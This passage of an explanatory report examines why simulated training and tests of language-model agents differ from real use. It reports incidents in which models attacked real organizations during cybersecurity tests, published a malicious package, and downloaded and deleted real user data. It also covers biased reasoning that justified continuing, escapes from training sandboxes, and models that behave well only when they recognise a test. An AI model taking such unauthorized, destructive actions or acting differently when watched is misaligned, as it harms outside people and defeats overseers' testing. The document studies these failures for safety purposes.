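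But a model's statements about its situation don't reliably explain its actions. In the real incident, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's researchers reran the model from points in the record with edited evidence. When there were stronger signs that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions did not meaningfully change until the evidence was unambiguous, when it stopped. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same tool results without the earlier history were much more likely to judge them real.

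Anthropic uses the term "biased reasoning" for cases where a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing the task. Models also don't always write down what influences them, so counting how often a model mentions a test is a poor measure of how much recognising a test affects its behaviour. It is more informative to change the evidence and see whether the model's actions change, as Anthropic did.

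### Simulated tasks connected to the real internet

A simulated robot can exploit errors in its simulator, but it can't damage physical objects. A language-model agent, however, issues the same kind of text commands in training as in real use, and the network settings determine whether a command reaches a practice server or a real business's systems.

The incident with Mythos 5 was one of four in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but configuration errors had left them connected. Anthropic describes three of the incidents in detail:

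- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the exercise's fictional target. It recognized that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, and it downloaded user data and deleted records.
- An internal research model concluded that it was on a replica of the whole internet. It later realized its mistake and stopped, but in most reruns it continued the attack.

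Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept referring to the internet as simulated. After the rerun experiments, it concluded that the models' recklessness and biased reasoning had also contributed. Its pre-release tests had not detected misalignment this severe. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

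In another test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, intentionally left internet access on while Mythos 5 attempted a hacking challenge. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 35%). This rate is weak evidence about ordinary use, because the test involved hacking and ran without Claude's usual cybersecurity safeguards.

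On October 9, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported less serious cases, some on websites run by US federal, state and local government agencies. Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal impact. The same day, it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company had already introduced a program that blocks attempts to escape a test environment and alerts a person.

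OpenAI had a similar problem during training. *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an internal model got online on September 20 through a badly configured server. OpenAI paused its most advanced training until October 1. A new rule requires its most advanced models to train with a stored copy of the web instead of the live one until better safeguards exist.

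OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, explains that the company also used its strongest models to test the new barriers. The models found flaws, including ways out of the virtual machines meant to contain them. Constantin reports that OpenAI sent fixes to the software's developers and found no easy escape that its monitors would miss, but the company expects future models to find flaws it doesn't know about. Complete isolation isn't yet possible, because tests need some outside connections to run and to let people watch them.

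A stored copy of the web is safer than the live web but less realistic. Its pages don't change and nobody replies to messages, so agents get no practice with changing pages or replies unless the designers simulate them. An agent could also infer that it is in training if it notices that no page is newer than a certain date.

### Does broad pretraining narrow the gap or hide it?

Before reinforcement learning, a language model is pretrained to predict text from an enormous collection, which covers subjects such as software errors, foreign languages and angry customers. The agent may therefore have already learned about things missing from the simulated shop, whereas a robot policy trained from scratch has been trained only on the floors in its simulator.

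Some of the evidence supports this. In *SEATauBench*, agents coped with a fourth and fifth language almost as well as with a second. GPT-5.5 still solved most tasks after the unannounced changes that Singh and colleagues made.

But a model may still have to learn when to use the knowledge it gained in pretraining. The models that copied Chinese words into English-only tools almost certainly knew the English equivalents, and the models that Singh and colleagues tested did much better once someone told them what had changed.

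Liu and colleagues say it is unknown whether larger models or more varied pretraining would close the gap without targeted training. Of the five models, GPT-5 had the smallest increase in errors from English to Chinese, but the models differ in too many ways to credit this to pretraining. The later Claude models' better results may also have another cause, since Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning.

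Pretraining can also hide the gap between behavior in simulation and in the real world, because it gives a model the knowledge to recognize a test. If a developer adds a tempting shortcut to a simulated shop, a language model may recognize the test and refuse the shortcut, then take it in a real shop. By contrast, a robot policy that can't handle wet floors will probably fail when an engineer adds one to its simulator.

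The case for pretraining is therefore stronger for competence than for safety. Pretraining probably helps agents cope with typos, unfamiliar error messages and new tools, and developers can check this by adding these to the simulator. Good behaviour in a simulated safety test is weaker evidence of how an agent will behave in real use, especially if the agent acts differently when the signs that it is being tested are changed.
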